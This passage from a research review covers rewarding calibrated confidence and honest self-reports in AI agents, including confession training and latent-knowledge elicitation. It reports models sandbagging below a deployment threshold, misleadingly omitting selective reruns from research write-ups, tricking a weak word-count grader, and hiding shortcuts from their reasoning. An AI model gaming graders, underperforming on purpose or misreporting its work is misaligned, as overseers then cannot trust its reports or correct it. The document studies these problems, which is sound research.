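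A reward-seeking model would suit these designs in one respect, because it would behave like the agent in the theory. A trainer could announce a safe, strictly proper reward and expect honest confidence and full effort, even on unfamiliar tasks. Wu and colleagues' model evidently did not behave this way, since it refused questions at about the same rate whatever the stated penalty for a wrong answer. The late copy of o3 came closer, keeping its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded.

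But the same copy usually broke its promise when it believed the opposite. A reward-seeker would look for any error in the reward, whereas a model without that tendency has to come across one by chance during training. If the Brier penalty were too heavy, a reward-seeker could work out when failing on purpose would earn more reward. If the grader accepted certain wrong answers, the reward-seeker would have a reason to find out which ones. And where it believed that nobody was grading, the reward would give it no reason to be honest.

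Some researchers at Redwood Research would use the tendency. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that if flawed training is likely to produce some unwanted motivation, developers should steer it towards a harmless form of reward-seeking. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving such models the reward they seek as long as developers don't catch them acting dangerously. The grader's errors limit this approach too, since the reward discourages only misconduct that developers can detect. It also depends on the model being motivated by reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood, argues that training could just as plausibly produce closely related motivations, and a model with one of those might not respond to the reward in the same way.

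## Do the designs extend to long tasks and to reports about the agent's own conduct?

A program can quickly check a short maths answer. An AI agent, a model that works with tools such as a code editor or a search engine, may take dozens of steps on one job, and it can change course or cut corners along the way. Its developer may want to know both how likely the job is to succeed and how the agent went about it.

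### Forecasts before, during and after the work

It isn't obvious what a confidence stated halfway through a long task should measure. Wu and colleagues asked for confidence in each step of a solution. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that this makes little sense for agents, because several next steps may lead to a working solution. It instead asks the agent at every step for the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Every forecast can then be scored against the final result.

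In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that need changes to several files. One copy of a model did each task and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second copy could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it could also see the finished changes, and in one version the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

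| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

These forecasts were worse than stating each model's actual success rate every time, which would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The best scores from forecasts made before or after the work were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

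Seeing the finished work didn't help the forecasters tell good work from bad. They did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking solutions reassure the forecasters. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster named the main risk beforehand and gave a 45 per cent chance of success. After seeing the changes, it gave 82 per cent, but the changes failed.

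Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about the same amount on jobs that succeeded as on jobs that failed. A developer who stopped a job whenever confidence dropped would therefore be about as likely to stop one that would succeed as one that would fail. With GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs also lowered the forecasts almost equally for good and bad solutions. With the other two models, it lowered the forecasts more for bad solutions, but again the difference could be chance.

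Barkan and colleagues asked agents to forecast their own success after every tool use on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end of a task than at the start, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during the task. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall instead, possibly because their prompt told the forecaster, a second copy of the model, to look for signs of confusion.

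Neither group trained its models to forecast, so these results show the starting point for such training. The training may be able to draw on information already present in the models' internal activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used these activations to predict the success of three open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Their predictions were consistently better than ones based on the models' output.

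### What changes in the reward

An agent that forecasts its success before a long job is in the same position as a salesperson under Gonik's plan, who forecasts sales before making them. Suppose the agent's reward is 1 for success, minus the Brier score, and it starts by stating a 10 per cent chance of success. Halfway through, it finds that extra work would raise its chance to 90 per cent but incur a 0.2 penalty for a longer response. Because of the early forecast, success is worth only 0.2 more than failure, so the extra work would add just 0.16 to the expected reward before the penalty, and the agent does better to skip it. A salesperson who has forecast too low also has a weaker incentive, because each order beyond the forecast earns $70 instead of $100.

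A developer could ask for three forecasts during the job and average their Brier scores. The agent could then raise the second and third to 90 per cent, and the extra work would add 0.59. However, the penalty for a false early forecast would be only a third as large.

Long jobs can also succeed in part. Let *y* be the fraction of the job that the agent completes and *r* its forecast of that fraction. The obvious reward, *y* − (*y* − *r*)², can favour a predictable method over one that completes more on average. With honest forecasts, a method that always completes half of the job earns 0.50. A method that is equally likely to complete all of the job or a fifth of it completes 60 per cent on average but earns an average of 0.44. Replacing the first *y* with *y*² fixes this by making the average reward for an honest forecast equal to the square of the average fraction completed, which is 0.25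 for the first method and 0.36 for the second. When a job can only succeed or fail, *y* is 1 or 0 and the two formulas are identical.

Long jobs also produce few results, which makes calibration hard to check. A perfectly calibrated agent that gives 20 jobs a 70 per cent chance each will usually succeed at between 10 and 18 of them, so 20 results aren't enough to tell whether an agent's true success rate is 60 or 80 per cent. Asking for 50 forecasts during each job doesn't help much, because all 50 depend on the same result.

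Some models become more selective after a few failures. In the coding contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate.

### Search results and error messages

An agent's confidence also depends on what its tools return. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model to use a search engine and another to run code, then examined confidence on questions the model got wrong with or without the tool. Learning to search raised average confidence in these wrong answers from 86 to 97 per cent on HotpotQA, while learning to run code lowered it from 97 to 89 per cent on a set of maths problems.

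Their explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not the result answers the question. This is plausible, but they tested the two tools on different subjects, which may explain part of the contrast.

They then trained search agents with several rewards. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Natural Questions, which it was trained on, and on a checked version of SimpleQA that was not used in training.

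| Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| 1 for success, Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
| 1 for success, Brier weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |

RLCR's reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but halved accuracy on Natural Questions. The model seems to have split the questions into two groups. Its accuracy, Brier score and AUROC match those of a model that states 100 per cent confidence on 31 per cent of the questions and zero on the rest, and gets all of the rest wrong.

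This reward never favours failure over success, although the behaviour looks like deliberate failure. But at a stated confidence of zero, right and wrong answers both receive zero reward, so a model that has drifted into stating zero has no incentive to answer correctly. The model was trained with GRPO, whose bias towards extreme forecasts may have caused the drift.

Xuan and colleagues' margin-separated reward gives a right answer at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. If its bonus for confident right answers and its penalty for confident wrong ones have the same weight *b*, the reward equals 1 + *b* for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus *b* times the Brier score. With *b* at 1, that is RLCR's reward with half the relative weight on the forecast, so the design is less novel than it looks. Its success is more evidence for penalising poor forecasts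 lightly when tasks are hard, although it left the model quite overconfident. All the models in this comparison were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their tasks had short answers.

### Write-ups that leave things out

A developer with a calibrated forecast would still not know how an agent got its result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI encountered this problem when it tested whether models could do original AI research. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to invent a training technique to rival a recent human one that they had not seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

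Both models' write-ups implied success, but when the models stopped making progress, they had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. If chance moves a score by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless method will appear to gain about a point and a half. The transcripts show that both models knew this selection would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own.

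Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work. A reward for calibrated confidence would not have prevented this and could have made it worse. If the grader had relied on the reported scores, a confident forecast of success would have been accurate.

### Rewarding an admission separately

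Epoch's researchers had to check the work themselves. A developer could also ask the agent what it did and reward a truthful reply, as in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. OpenAI uses that score to train only the confession, and the task reward to train only the answer.

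An invented example shows why the separation matters. A model has cheated on a programming test, and the grader hasn't noticed, so the model would earn 1 for the task. It earns another 0.3 if the grader believes its report about whether it cheated. The grader always believes an admission and disbelieves a denial half the time.

| Design | Expected reward for admitting | Expected reward for denying |
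|---|---|---|
| One reward, and a model known to have cheated gets nothing for the task | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Separate rewards | 1.30 | 1.15 |

With a single reward, admitting misconduct gives the grader the evidence it needs to take away the 1, so the agent gets a higher reward by denying it. RLCR can safely combine its two rewards because the checker determines whether the answer was right without relying on the agent's stated confidence, so stating low confidence doesn't expose an error the checker would have missed. Confessions are for misconduct the grader doesn't detect. If the grader did detect it, as OpenAI points out, the developer could penalise it directly.

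The drawback is that cheating still earns 1. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour and do not prevent it.

The grader of the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests, so trying to trick them earns more reward on average. A model that has tricked the tests can easily show how it did so, and a grader can check one specific admission far more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half of the time, it earns more reward on average than a lie that works half of the time.

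OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak grader that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader became worse at spotting the model's failures. The same grader judged the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

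In a broader test, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. That figure is more reassuring if the model misbehaved often. If it broke its instructions in 20 per cent of cases, it would have concealed 22 per cent of its violations, compared with 5.5 per cent if it broke them in 80 per cent of cases.

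Most of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty can't make a model admit something it doesn't know. Other gaps look more like the write-ups in Epoch's test. Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse in one evaluation, where the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. They also warn that a model may answer the confession questions honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

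The design also depends on the developer's promise that nothing in a confession will count against the model in training. If the developer began using confessions to find and penalise shortcuts, a reward-seeking model would have a reason to stop confessing, just as factory managers hid their capacity from planners who used it to raise their targets.

### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

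Google has published an example of training that did discourage admissions. A shortcut often appears in a model's written reasoning before the model takes it, so developers can read the reasoning as a kind of unprompted report. Google analysed a small run in which training had acted directly on this reasoning, to estimate the effect. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model.

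Language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If shortcuts increased in line with those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure therefore probably caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, although both figures for unmentioned shortcuts come from the one small run, which was not part of any released model. This can happen without any intent to hide shortcuts, because training favours unmentioned shortcuts if only the mentioned ones lose reward.

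### Questions that nobody can check

Every scoring rule compares a report with an outcome. When the report is about whether the agent took a shortcut, the only outcome available may be a grader's opinion. The agent then scores best by predicting that opinion, as it does with any unreliable grader.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the general problem of how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. They call an answer *honest* if it is what the system considers most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct.

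One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether programs contain errors, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the model could learn to report either whether a program is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. Both earn full reward in training, and their answers differ only later, on programs whose errors are too subtle for the engineer to see.

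Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes can be learned, every agent that maximizes its reward in all circumstances will be dishonest. It will give the answers the evaluator believes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

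The second result is more troubling for a developer, because perfect labels don't remove the risk. But it assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform equally well in training, and it shows only that training *may* produce an imitator, not how likely that is. Both results concern ideal agents that make the best possible choice however their circumstances change, which no existing model does. The proofs also assume that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Without that assumption, honesty would probably be harder to obtain, since a question might refer to something that isn't in the agent's picture of the world.

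Honesty is easier to reward on questions whose answers developers can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers there also rewards honest ones. Developers can make more questions checkable by collecting better evidence. For example, a log of every training run would have made the reruns in Epoch's test observable.

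For questions whose answers a developer still can't check, the developer needs a method that favors honest agents over imitators. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The predictors that Mammen and colleagues built are a modest step in that direction, but they predicted success on tasks with known results, and it is unclear how well such tools would work where nobody can supply the right answer. Confession training relies instead on an honest account being easier to produce than a convincing lie. If it is, training should tend to find the honest model first. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but it means that a developer can't establish it from the model's answers alone.
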